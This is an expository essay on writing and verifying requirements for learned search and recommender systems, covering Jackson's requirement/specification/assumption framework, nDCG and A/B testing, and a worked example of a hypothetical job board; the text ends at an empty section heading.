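# Writing and verifying requirements for machine-learned search and recommendation systems

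## Requirements, verification and how search and recommendation are judged today

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering in which developers work out what a system must achieve and write it down precisely enough that someone can later check whether the system achieves it. Engineers practise it most strictly where mistakes have serious consequences, as in aircraft controls. Teams that build search engines and recommender systems mostly train a model on data, compare its average score with that of the version already running, and keep whichever scores higher.

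On a hypothetical job board, visitors can search for vacancies, and those with an account also see recommended jobs. Both lists come from learned rankers, which are models that learn from data how to score and order items for a query or a user. The board's owners can easily check whether this month's ranker beats last month's, but they have to write down what job seekers need before they can check whether the ranker meets those needs.

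### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Much of the vocabulary comes from the software researcher Michael Jackson. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) placed requirements in the world around the machine, not in the machine. His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to a floor when someone there presses the button. That wish is not about software, and the software can control the car only indirectly, by switching a motor on and off and reading sensors in the shaft.

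Facts about the equipment connect the requirement to a rule the controller can follow. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The controller can therefore run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on, then switch it off. The car stops 0.25 inch below the floor.

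The customer's wish is a *requirement*, a condition in the world that the system must bring about or keep, stated so that someone can tell whether it holds. The rule for the motor is a *specification*. It describes the system's own behaviour, in terms of things the system can sense or control, and given stated assumptions about the world it is enough to meet the requirement. The facts about sensors and stopping distance are *domain assumptions*, statements about users, items or surroundings that must be true for the specification to deliver the requirement. Jackson's relation between them is

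$$\text{assumptions},\ \text{specification} \vdash \text{requirement}$$

where the symbol means that the right side follows from the left. He insists on a deduction: anyone holding the assumptions and the specification should be able to derive the requirement without knowing anything further about lifts.

The relation also shows how a system can meet its specification and still fail. If the machinery wears until the car runs on for 10 inches, the software still behaves exactly as specified, but the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor and people trip over the edge.

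Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people, is a standard example of a sound requirement defeated by a wrong assumption. According to *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Kästner's *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), the requirement was that the thrust reversers must not engage in the air. Software cannot directly observe whether a plane is in the air, so the designers assumed that it was on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, and the software blocked the reversers as specified. Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) gives a simpler trigger, wheel rotation alone, and treats the failed reversers and spoilers as a major factor among several.

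On the job board, one requirement might be that no job among the first ten results was filled more than 24 hours ago. The software cannot observe whether a job is filled, but it can read a listing's status field, so the specification is that the page contains no listing whose status is "closed" at the moment of display. The requirement follows from this specification together with the bridging assumption that employers close a listing within 24 hours of filling the job. If employers forget, the page can be full of jobs that are no longer open while the software passes every test derived from its specification.

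The owners have several options, some of which don't involve code. They could hide any listing that its employer has not confirmed in the past two weeks, which would support a weaker requirement than the original. They could also change employers' behaviour, for example by charging for listings that stay up after the job has gone. Some requirements cannot be met without a change of that kind. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot identify who pressed which button or who left, so no program can meet this requirement with it. Similarly, the job board could not meet a requirement that recommended jobs lead to lasting employment unless employers reported back.

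Learned rankers bring in further assumptions, about their training data. *Gathering Requirements* considers an online shop whose recommender should rank highly the products that many customers like. A team that trains it on past reviews is assuming that the reviews are honest, that the reviewers are representative of buyers, and that opinions from two years ago still hold. Products that rank high early on also sell more and collect more reviews, which keeps them high whether or not people like them best. Once a team has written these assumptions down, it may decide that the requirement is unrealistic as it stands and retreat to something narrower. (Whether anyone can write a specification for behaviour that a model has learned is itself in dispute.)

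### Verification, validation and the V-model

*Verification* is checking that the system meets its written requirements or specification. *Validation* is checking that the written requirements capture what people need. Easterbrook divides each into two checks. The verification checks are whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification together with the domain assumptions satisfies the requirement. The validation checks are whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found and understood the relevant facts about the world.

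Two possible faults on the job board show why the distinction is useful. In the first, the filter for closed listings reads a copy of the database that is refreshed only at night, so a listing closed at noon stays visible until the next morning. This contradicts the specification, and a tester can find the fault through verification, by closing a listing and reloading the page. In the second, the filter works perfectly, but a fifth of employers never close their listings. Testing the software will not reveal this. Somebody has to validate the domain assumption that employers close their listings, by calling employers and asking. Easterbrook regards verification as objective in principle, provided people write the statements precisely enough. He regards validation as always partly a matter of judgment, because people can disagree about what is true of the world or what users want. He also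 warns that this vocabulary is not universal. Many authors, and the 1998 IEEE standard on requirements, do not distinguish requirements from specifications.

The V-model, which German and American engineers developed independently in the 1980s, arranges such checks in a V. Engineers work down the left arm from user needs to requirements for the whole system, and then to requirements for each component. They build the components at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing each component against its own description, the assembled system against the system specification, and the finished product against the original user needs. Each level of requirements therefore has a matching level of testing. In strict use, each requirement has at least one acceptance test and each acceptance test traces back to a requirement, so engineers can tell from a failed test which requirement is at risk.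 Projects seldom follow the single left-to-right pass that the diagram suggests. Easterbrook points out that users who see an early prototype usually think of new things they want, so the problem statement keeps changing while the solution develops. This objection weakens the model's sequence of stages more than its pairing of requirements with tests.

### Inside a learned ranker

Search and recommendation have the same basic task, though they look different to the visitor. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes both as presenting items from a repository that help to satisfy a person's need for information. A search user types in that need, whereas a recommender has to infer it, largely from what the person did before.

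Search and recommendation systems each combine several models. In *Production Ranking Systems*, Iqbal, Subedi and Aryafar (2019) reviewed how companies build rankers and found a "system of systems". Companies build them this way because elaborate models rank better but are slower to run, and users expect an answer in a fraction of a second. They therefore do the heavy computation beforehand and narrow down the candidates in stages.

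Suppose the job board holds 200,000 vacancies. Before anyone searches, its engineers turn logs of clicks and applications, along with the text of the listings, into training data. They use this data to train a model that maps each job and query to an *embedding*, a point in a space where closeness stands for relevance. *Candidate retrieval* then finds, say, the 500 jobs nearest to the query. Comparing a query with every item in a catalogue of millions takes too long, so large systems use approximate methods, which can miss some of the nearest items.

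A second model does the *scoring*. It can use more information about each of the 500, such as the visitor's earlier applications, and the board sorts them by its scores. Iqbal and colleagues describe the pairwise method as the most popular way to train this model. The model sees two items at a time, typically one that a past user clicked and one that the user did not, and learns to predict which people are more likely to choose.

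*Re-ranking* adjusts the order based on the whole list, for instance to prevent one large employer from taking all ten places on the first page. *Filters* remove what must not appear, such as closed listings. Some systems filter before scoring and others after.

The learned parts are mainly in retrieval and scoring. Re-ranking may use a model or a few rules, and filters are usually ordinary code. Programmers can therefore use ordinary software tests to check the specification about closed listings, but a requirement that suitable jobs come first depends on all the learned parts at once. If retrieval misses the best vacancy, no later stage can put it back. Iqbal and colleagues complain that engineers test mostly after candidate selection and after final ranking, although a change in any one layer can affect how the others behave, and this makes it hard to trace a poor result to its source.

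The training data are also flawed, because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. A model trained on raw clicks can end up reproducing the ranking that was used to collect them.

### Offline scores and live experiments

Teams judge rankers in two main ways. In *offline evaluation*, they run the ranker on a fixed set of queries and compare its output with *relevance judgments*, labels for how well an item serves a query or user, which a person or a model may assign. The items, queries and judgments together make up a test collection. Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, trace the method back nearly fifty years. Early collections were small enough for people to judge every item against every query. This became impractical when TREC, a series of shared evaluations that began in 1992, increased the volume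 of material a hundredfold or more. The organisers resorted to pooling, in which assessors judge only a pool of items that the competing systems returned.

Outside assessors can judge search results more reliably than recommendations. An assessor can read the query "night nurse" and see which vacancies fit it. Only the user can say whether a recommended job appeals, so recommender teams often infer labels from behaviour. Ekstrand and colleagues caution that the same signal can mean different things: a click may suggest that a web page was useful, but a news reader may get everything she needed from the headline without clicking.

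To turn labels into one number for a ranked list, most measures add up the value of the items and give less weight to the lower positions. The weights amount to a model of how people read, since they estimate the chance that a user looks that far down. The measure *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) commonly uses

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{r} \frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

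where $g_r$ is the grade of the item at position $r$. The result lies between 0 and 1. Say the job board's assessors grade vacancies from 0 (useless) to 3 (just right), and version A of the ranker answers "night nurse" like this:

| Position | Vacancy | Grade | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night nurse, city hospital | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Night nurse, private clinic (filled last week, never closed) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
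| 3 | Nurse on rotating shifts, city hospital | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Night care assistant | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Night nurse, a town one hour away | 2 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The credits add up to 5.20. If these five are the only vacancies with judgments for the query, the best order has grades 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and scores 5.69, so nDCG is 5.20 / 5.69 = 0.91. If more vacancies have judgments, the best order must be chosen from all of them, including good ones that the ranker left out. Otherwise, five poor vacancies in the right order would score a perfect 1. Some teams use $2^{g}-1$ instead of $g$, which gives more weight to top grades. A team repeats the calculation for every query in the collection and takes the mean, which can hide bad results on individual queries.

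The second way is the *A/B test*, a live experiment in which the board randomly assigns visitors to version A or version B and compares what they do. If 4.3% of visitors in group B apply for a job against 4.1% in group A, and the groups are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, the difference can be attributed to the ranker because visitors were assigned at random. This makes the A/B test stronger evidence than offline scoring of how real users respond. However, it exposes real people to a version that may be worse. Traffic is also limited, so teams stop poor experiments early or run several at once on the same visitors.

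Suppose version B swaps the second and fourth results for "night nurse". The care assistant's job moves up to second place and the filled vacancy moves down to fourth, so B scores higher than A on this query, with an nDCG of 0.95 instead of 0.91. But both pages still contain a job that was filled a week ago, so both break the requirement. The A/B test would not help either, because a visitor who applies to the clinic counts as a success.

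A long series of such comparisons can also give a false impression of progress. When Zobel and colleagues put retrieval systems from 1994 to 2008 on a common scale, they found little or no evidence of improvement. The published gains seemed to come largely from comparisons with weak baselines. Zobel and colleagues wanted new fields to define their tasks as "problems to be measurably solved, rather than collections to be endlessly iterated over".

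To verify a requirement, the team must judge whether one version is good enough by itself, regardless of how its predecessor scored. It can use the same measurements if it sets an *acceptance threshold* in advance, the value a measurement must reach for the requirement to count as met. Unlike a comparison of A with B, this requires someone at the job board to explain why 0.95 would be enough for a nurse looking for work and 0.91 would not.

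## What can be specified for a system that learns from data

Before the owners of the job board can set thresholds, they have to decide which behaviours to specify. They can't specify all of them, as they would try to with ordinary software, because developers train a ranker when nobody knows how to write down the right order for every query. A rule for "night nurse", for example, would have to rank a clinic ten minutes away with rotating shifts above or below a hospital an hour away with fixed nights, and two people who type the same words may want opposite orders.

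Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some think a learned system has no specification to check it against. Others look for a substitute in the data or in the people who can do the task by hand. A third group thinks engineers give up on specification too early, since they usually know some rules before they collect any data.

### No written right answer

Kästner illustrates the difficulty by comparing two functions. The first takes a date and returns the following day in the Gregorian calendar. Its description determines the correct output for every input, so a single wrong date is a bug, even if the function is right 99% of the time. The second takes an audio file and returns the text spoken in it. A programmer can see what this function is for, but cannot tell from the description whether a transcript with two wrong words is good enough.

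Most trained models are deterministic once in use, so the same ranker with the same query and the same listings produces the same page. Randomness is therefore not what makes these systems hard to specify. Repeating a measurement of a program's speed averages out the noise, but repeating the query "night nurse" a thousand times would not help a tester judge whether the page was right.

Kästner therefore classes checking a model as validation. In his account, training takes the place of requirements work, generalising from examples to a rule much as a requirements engineer generalises from interviews. The trained model is then a specification derived from data, and turning it into running code is routine. Asking whether the training data were representative is like asking whether the engineer interviewed the right people. However, hardly anyone can read a trained model, whereas customers can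 read a written specification and object to it.

If the job board's ranker is its own specification, it always meets that specification. Suppose the model has learned from clicks to rank listings with "earn up to" in the title near the top. The code reproduces this, so by this definition there is no bug, and the owners will discover the problem only by finding out what job seekers think of the results. Teams do learn about relevance this way, but calling the model a specification stretches the word. The numbers inside a ranker completely determine its behaviour, but nobody can derive from them that a nurse will find a suitable job, as Jackson would require. They also change with every retraining, so the team would have no fixed standard for checking next month's version.

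The argument is strongest for the complete mapping from queries to ordered lists. Kästner accepts that developers can state and test individual behaviours of a model, which he calls partial specifications. He also notes that complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software, where teams manage with vague and incomplete ones. The job board can forbid closed listings without having a rule for ordering 200,000 vacancies.

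### Taking the standard from data or from people

Teams already judge their models by test data. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) suggest treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. They write about automated driving, where developers, as elsewhere, commonly split one body of data into training and test sets. The two sets resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles what the car will meet on the road. They want the developer and client to agree first on the conditions of use and on how well the model must perform in each. The developer then collects test data to match those conditions and designs the training data to reach the required performance.

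In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. During the day, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because pedestrians are numerous and take priority. At night, it must recognise 85% of each.

The job board could write a similar table for its queries, such as the one below, which uses invented figures. The third column gives the required share of queries that have a suitable vacancy among the first five results, and the last column gives the share that one ranker under consideration achieves.

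| Kind of query | Share of test queries | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title ("night nurse") | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Employer's name | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| Place only | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Description ("work with animals") | 10% | 75% | 45% |
| All queries | 100% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

The candidate has the same average as a ranker that only just meets all four requirements, but it fails most people who describe the work they want instead of naming it. The owners can also use the second column to tell when their test data no longer represent live queries, for example if descriptions grow to 30% of those queries as visitors get used to typing whole sentences.

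Kuwajima and his co-authors concede that nobody has an organised way to describe a model's environment or to tell when test data are complete. One catalogue of hazards for computer vision already had 1,469 entries, and combinations of conditions soon become too numerous to test. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* proposes measuring the quality of sample data by how much of the written requirements they cover. This measure only works if requirements have already been written, so test data can make a requirement more precise but can't replace it.

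Labels are a further problem for rankers. Annotators will rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but whether a job is "suitable" is an opinion that an assessor forms under instructions. If those instructions leave out commuting distance, the labels will contain no requirement about it, however many there are. Much of the specification is therefore in the instructions, and the owners should review them as carefully as a contract. Vacancies also expire, so most of the jobs in the test data will be gone within a few months. The job board must either keep labelling new ones or test on a frozen copy that looks less and less like the live site.

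In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry uses human performance as the standard. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is a clear instruction, but nobody can turn it into a procedure that finds all such images and no others. Berry therefore accepts what humans do in practice as correct, while trying to avoid their biases. Experts classify a set of images by hand to create a reference set, and their average score against it shows what people can achieve. In a life-critical task, a program that does worse should not replace them. Berry guesses that people would score about 99% on stop signs, but says this needs testing.

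On this view, a specification consists of the measures, their acceptable values, and the facts about the context that justify those values. Without the context, the scores can be impossible to interpret. Berry imagines one program that collects stop-sign images for later training and another that looks for stop signs from a moving car. Staff have time to remove the first program's false alarms, so its owners can tolerate many of them in exchange for missing few signs. Nobody in the car has time to check, and each false alarm may cause another driver to hit the car from behind.

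Berry fits all this into Jackson's relation between assumptions, specification and requirement. The requirement is to find the images as well as a human would, and the measures and criteria are the specification. But the specification is now empirical, since it includes data about the world, and whether meeting it satisfies the requirement is also an empirical question. Berry also expects the final verdict to involve judgment, for instance when one measure just misses its threshold and all the others pass.

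Kästner would call the same measurements validation. Much of this disagreement disappears once a team has written down a requirement. If the job board has committed to showing a suitable vacancy among the first five results for 95% of job-title queries, measuring that rate is verification, while asking whether 95% is the right figure, or whether job seekers would agree with the team's definition of "suitable", is validation.

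Human performance is a harder standard to apply to a ranker than to a stop-sign detector. Two experts who disagree about a stop sign cannot both be right, but two nurses who disagree about the best night job can. A score for agreement between assessors of a ranker therefore partly measures how much tastes differ. Only the visitor can judge recommended jobs, and the visitor has seen almost none of the catalogue. No recruiter does what the search box does, since reading 200,000 vacancies at ten seconds each would take about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. The owners could still ask experienced recruiters to order a shortlist of fifty vacancies for a query and compare the ranker's order with theirs. That would test the scoring stage against a human standard, but not retrieval.

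### Rules known in advance

Before anyone has collected data or hired an assessor, people can often name things that a system must never do. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should write such rules first, let them shape everything that follows, and treat accuracy as one requirement among several. They cite two cases in which accurate models broke basic rules.

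The first uses videos of road traffic. For each object in a frame, a model can choose among 41 labels, and 243 logical rules determine which combinations make sense. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. Researchers trained six state-of-the-art models on the videos. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the researchers set for attaching a label. Some of the human annotations in the training data also broke the rules.

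The second case is diabetes prediction, where a person's chance of developing the disease within six years can't be lower than their chance within five. Giunchiglia and her co-authors trained models to predict the risk over each period from one to ten years, using records from UK Biobank, a large health study. About 20% of patients received at least one prediction that was lower than the one for a shorter period when the models used logistic regression or random forests, two older methods. More than 99% did when the models used neural networks or XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The random forests had the lowest accuracy score at five years and the fewest violations of the rule.

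The set-up partly explains these violations. The researchers trained a separate model for each period, with nothing to tie the ten predictions together, and they counted a patient as a violation however small the dip. They expect little direct harm from this fault. Still, the cases are good evidence that a high score gives no assurance that a model follows even very simple rules. A team that wants a rule to hold has to test for it. If the model breaks the rule, the team has to either build it into the model, using existing methods, or enforce it elsewhere in the system.

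The job board's owners know from the start that no vacancy may appear twice on a page, and that someone who ticks "part-time" must see only part-time jobs. They also know that widening the search from 10 to 20 kilometres cannot reduce the number of matching vacancies, which is the same kind of rule as the one about diabetes risk. None of these rules depends on taste, so a page of unappealing jobs can satisfy them all.

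A wish can become a rule of this kind only if someone can check the result. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify the outcome. The paper is about large language models, but the distinction is just as useful for ranking. "Solve $x^3 - x = 0$" provides both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but a person who has to ask it may not notice that "Mississippi" is wrong. A request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style provides neither, and the person making it may not know what a good poem looks like until they see one.

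"Nearest jobs first" is a clear instruction, and the results can be verified as long as the listings have addresses. "Best-paid jobs first" is also clear, but nobody can verify it for listings with no salary. "Jobs this visitor would enjoy" is open to interpretation and hard to verify.

Some ambiguity is easy to remove. Stoica and his co-authors give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, and who may be driving from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. The system can ask which places the user means, or state its assumption in the answer. The job board could respond to a search for "nurse" with a checkbox for night shifts, or show "within 20 km of your address" above the results. A tester can then check conditions that the ranker would otherwise have had to guess.

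A specification can also be unambiguous without promising the same result every time. Stoica and his co-authors give the example of a queue where customers arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ and a server can handle them at an average rate $\mu$. With 8 arrivals an hour and a capacity of 10, the server is busy $\lambda/\mu = 80\%$ of the time, and the average customer spends $1/(\mu-\lambda)$, or half an hour, waiting and being served. A large enough sample of customers can refute that average, though one long wait cannot. A requirement about a rate can therefore be as precise as a requirement about every case. Counting is the difficult part for a ranker, because people must first agree which results are suitable.

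### Comparison with a bridge

People who build rankers mostly find out how well one works by building it and measuring. In some other fields, designers can calculate such things in advance. Someone who knows how fast customers arrive and how fast they are served can calculate the average wait at a counter before it opens. Structural engineers make similar calculations for bridges. If a load $P$ rests halfway along a simple beam of length $L$, supported at both ends, the greatest bending moment is $PL/4$, so they know before ordering steel that doubling the span will double that moment.

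In a 2012 award lecture, Norbert Fuhr argued that information retrieval, the field behind search engines, should be treated as an engineering science. In autumn 2017, he and other researchers in retrieval, language processing and recommendation met for a week at Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what it would take to predict a system's performance. Ferro, Fuhr and colleagues (2018), in *The Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop on Performance Modeling and Prediction*, report that the field predicts performance poorly. Results on one test collection often fail to carry over to another, even when the two appear to share the same features. Offline scores are poor predictors of changes in user satisfaction, because researchers do not understand well how the measures relate to what users experience. Heavy reuse of a test collection makes the problem worse, because each new team has learned from earlier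 results on the same data and its significance tests do not account for those earlier attempts.

As a remedy, the group proposes that developers identify a method's assumptions, find out how far they hold in a given application, and model how much performance suffers where they do not. Ferro and his co-authors distinguish *fundamental assumptions*, without which a method has no basis, from *convenience assumptions*, which only simplify the mathematics. A recommender that matches job descriptions to a visitor's earlier applications rests on the fundamental assumption that features of the jobs help to explain her choices. If they don't, it will do no better than chance. The nDCG measure relies on the convenience assumption that the value of one result does not depend on the others, so it would give a perfect score to five copies of the same excellent vacancy.

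A false assumption is not always harmful. Online shops profit from methods that treat products as interchangeable, although products plainly are not. Developers need to know how much damage a given violation does. Ferro and his co-authors recommend finding out by simulation, in which researchers can violate one assumption by a known amount and observe the effect.

For some requirements the job board can do a small version of this on paper. Suppose a share $p$ of the listings that look open are for jobs already filled, and these are spread evenly through the results. The chance that a page of ten contains at least one is

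$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which is 40% when $p$ is 5%, 65% when it is 10% and 89% when it is 20%. The owners can see from this, before training anything, that no ranker will keep filled jobs off most first pages while a tenth of employers' listings are out of date, unless it can somehow detect them. The even spread is a convenience assumption, and probably a generous one, since attractive jobs tend to fill quickly and also rank high. A simulation with the real ranker would show how much worse the figures are.

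No such formula gives the share of nurses who will find a suitable job. The owners can estimate it by sampling queries, and the estimate should hold for further queries of the same kind. If the board opens in another country, they will have to measure again. Bridge engineers also use approximations. Newton's laws, as Kästner points out, fail at very high speeds and very small scales. But two centuries of experiments have shown where those laws can be trusted, and builders of rankers seldom know as clearly where their model stops working. Until they do, a requirement for a ranker should state the conditions it covers, such as the country, the language and the kinds of query.

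### Sorting the behaviours

Requirements researchers have not agreed on a procedure for deciding what to specify. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes a framework for machine-learning requirements on the premise that the field still needs a systematic process. For the job board, roughly sorting requirements by the kind of evidence that could show a failure is enough to begin with.

| How the owners can specify it | Example | What counts as failure |
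|---|---|---|
| Exactly | A visitor who ticks "part-time" sees only listings marked part-time | One wrong listing |
| As a rate | At least 95% of job-title queries have a suitable vacancy in the first five | A rate below 95%, on a large enough sample |
| As a relation between outputs | "Night nurse" and "nurse, nights" return mostly the same ten vacancies | Too little overlap |
| By judgment | Recommendations include jobs that visitors would not have thought of but are glad to see | The people appointed to review sample lists find them wanting |

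A behaviour belongs in the first row if a tester can decide whether it is right by looking at a single page, without asking for anyone's opinion. A trained model may still get it wrong, as the red-and-green traffic lights show, so the owners will usually do better to put such a rule in a filter.

Rates suit behaviours where people can label individual cases and everyone accepts some mistakes. The requirement has to state the target rate, the population of queries it covers and the labelling instructions. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* and concluded that requirements engineers must understand performance measures to write good functional requirements. Requirements engineers also need to work out how many people a percentage affects. On a job board with 100,000 searches a day, a filter that keeps 99% of result pages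 free of fraudulent advertisements still leaves 1,000 pages a day that contain one. If the owners find that intolerable, a better average will not be enough, and they may have to verify employers before publishing their listings.

Even when the correct list of results is unknown, a requirement can specify how two lists should compare, for example that two wordings of the same job search should return the same vacancies. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. They can check it without the expense of labelling results, but a ranker that returns the same ten bad vacancies for both wordings will pass.

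The rest is a matter of judgment, even when scores are good, and it may include much of what visitors care about. *Development of recommendation systems for software engineering* (2021) warns that users may remain unconvinced that recommendations are relevant even after an evaluation with adequate metrics. The owners can still specify who will review the lists, how many they will review and how often, and who can hold back a release if the reviewers are unhappy.

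The same promise can be an exact condition or a rate, depending on whether it concerns the software or the world. "No listing with the status closed" is exact. The owners can check "no job that was filled more than 24 hours ago" only by asking a sample of employers, so in practice they will have to settle for a rate. They can also move a behaviour from one category to the other by changing the product. When the ranker has to infer from the word "night" that a visitor wants night work, success is a rate, but adding a "night shifts only" box turns the same wish into an exact condition on a field in the listing. Employers then have to enter shift times for every job, and the owners have one more domain assumption to check.

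## Finding out what is needed and writing it so that it can be checked

If the job board's owners ask visitors, employers and their own staff what the search box should do, most of them will answer with some version of "show relevant jobs". Nobody disagrees with this wish, and no test can fail it. To get from there to statements that a tester can refute, the owners can follow a procedure:

1. List the people whom the board affects.
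2. Collect their needs, along with the board's past failures.
3. Settle the conflicts between those needs.
4. Write each requirement with a subject, condition, measure, threshold, population and evidence.
5. Record its domain assumptions.
6. Link it to the test that checks it.

They will probably repeat the steps, because people often notice what they need only when they see something that lacks it.

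### The people affected

Job seekers are the most obvious stakeholders in a job board, but a nurse who needs work by Monday and one who browses twice a year want different things from the same page. Employers supply the job postings and want applicants who fit. The board's owners need income. Some stakeholders never visit the board, such as a firm whose name a fraudster has put on a fake posting.

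To avoid overlooking anyone's interests, the owners could start from a checklist. *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, lists 45 points to discuss. It separates what the organisation wants (such as more revenue) from what users want (for a recommender, content they will enjoy) and from what the model must achieve (such as a given accuracy). A team that mixes these up can easily report a gain in accuracy as a gain for users. Other entries cover who is responsible for an unexpected result and how strongly the system pushes users towards its suggestions. Eight professionals who discussed the catalogue had not been explicitly aware of many of the concerns, but they recognised them as relevant. Their discussion did not test whether the catalogue helps teams write better requirements.

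The same person can also have opposite needs at different moments. *Modelling Requirements for Content Recommendation Systems* (Bouraga, Jureta and Faulkner, 2016) studies social networks, where people constantly switch between posting and receiving what others post. Its diagram of the goals uses i-star, a notation that shows what each party wants and how the parties depend on one another. In the diagram, notifying a user about a friend's post helps the goal "generate more content" and hurts the goal "mitigate information overload", while withholding the notification does the reverse.

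The notation could show that one user has both roles, but not the moment when a reply turns a receiver into a poster, so Bouraga and her co-authors added a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from one condition to the next as events happen. The two diagrams don't match exactly. When a reply comes in, a token is placed on "mitigate information overload" in the Petri net, although the i-star diagram shows replies making overload worse. The token apparently means only that the event affects the goal, for better or worse.

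Employers on the job board switch roles in a similar way. When they post a job, they want many applications, but a week later, when they have to read them, they want a few good ones. Owners who interview employers only at the time of posting will hear about only the first need and build a ranker that sends every posting to as many people as possible.

### Needs and past failures

People find it hard to describe good recommendations in the abstract, so it helps to show them examples. *Development of recommendation systems for software engineering* describes how researchers spent six months working out with six industrial partners what tools for programmers should recommend. The researchers built small demonstrations that paired an input with the recommendations it should produce. For one tool, the partners themselves supplied half-written code and the suggestions they expected. The job board's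 owners could ask twenty job seekers to bring a recent search and pick out the postings that should have come up. These pairs would also serve as the first test cases, though they would cover only the situations those twenty people brought.

Experiments with users can reveal conditions that nobody thought to mention. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for RAG Systems*, Sporsem and Ulfsnes (2025) studied a maritime service provider whose data scientists were building a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system for experts. The system searches 500,000 past answers, and a language model writes a new answer from the results. New rules had made some of the old answers out of date, so an old answer could match a question closely and still be wrong. Users expected the AI to be perfect. The data scientists had to try out versions with users to learn what the search should return in this setting,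 which Sporsem and Ulfsnes call *retrieval requirements*. Where retrieval fell short, they compensated with filters and human checking. Sporsem and Ulfsnes describe a five-stage process for this work but had not yet measured its effects.

A system can also question the user directly. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a commercial tool that does the job board's task in reverse, finding people for recruiters. A typical request is for machine-learning engineers who are moving into biotech research. The paper treats such a request as an unfinished requirement because it leaves out how senior the people should be, how many the recruiter wants and what counts as "moving". The agent asks up to four questions, one at a time, on topics such as location, pay and experience, then asks the recruiter to confirm the resulting requirement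 before it searches.

The test of the questions used 40 detailed requests, averaging 6.2 constraints each, with a random half of the constraints hidden. A second language model, given the full request, played the recruiter. A single reading of the shortened request recovered 13.8% of the hidden constraints, and the interview recovered 67.5%. The gain was largest for location, where recovery rose from 0% to 75%. However, the share of all constraints captured, hidden or not, rose only from 29% to 41%, which is hard to explain unless the interview lost constraints that the request had stated openly. A simulated recruiter with a complete set of requirements is also easier to interview than a real one. The result supports asking about place and dates, which people tend to leave out, but it gives little evidence of how well the questions would work on someone who hasn't made up their mind.

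Past failures are often easier to collect than needs. The owners can read the complaints inbox, look for searches that visitors reworded several times before giving up, and ask the staff who answer the phone what makes employers angry. Each failure suggests a requirement and an example to test it with. Suppose the job board's inbox contains complaints about jobs that were no longer available and about postings that promised higher pay than the employer offered. A welder writes that the search box works only for office jobs. Another applicant has opened a second account under a different first name and wants to know why it gets better recommendations.

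Published lists can help the owners notice what is missing from their own. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) derives 12 requirements, including security and data protection, from a literature review and interviews at companies. Portugal, Alencar and Cowan (2015), in *Requirements Engineering for General Recommender Systems*, concentrate on data because they consider identifying what data a recommender needs to be laborious and error-prone. They searched for recommender case studies published between 2013 and 2015, kept 61 of the 93 results, and sorted the user data in them into categories, including education, occupation, ratings and clicks. The list includes "desired position" and "expected salary", so the owners of a job board that records neither should probably check whether it needs them. The list also includes users' medication and the position of their eyes, but the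 use of such data in earlier recommenders is no evidence that a new system needs it or ought to have it.

### Conflicts

Some needs will conflict. Employers would like to pay for a higher place in the results, whereas job seekers want the best match first. An employer may want to keep a posting open after filling the job, to collect CVs for next time. Engineers who spend a month improving results for welders can't spend that month improving them for nurses, who search far more often.

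Diagrams such as those by Bouraga and colleagues show where needs conflict, but their plus and minus signs don't show how large each effect is, so someone still has to decide between the needs. The owners can often turn one need into a limit and pursue the other within it. For example, they might let employers pay for a higher place only in searches that their posting suits. The owners should write down who made the decision and why, because the employer who lost the argument will raise it again.

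He and colleagues resolved such a conflict in favour of long lists. They argue that a recruiter can quickly discard a poor candidate but cannot recover one that the search missed. They therefore pooled the relevant people found by 21 systems and scored each system by the share of the pool it had found. Their agent found 24.1% and the runner-up 12.6%. When 30 professional headhunters compared lists from several of the systems, 25 preferred the agent's, which broadly supports the decision. But the headhunters ranked the language model GLM-5.2 third, even though it had found only 6% to 7% of the pool. They apparently liked reading its short, focused lists, which the chosen measure penalises.

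### From a wish to a requirement

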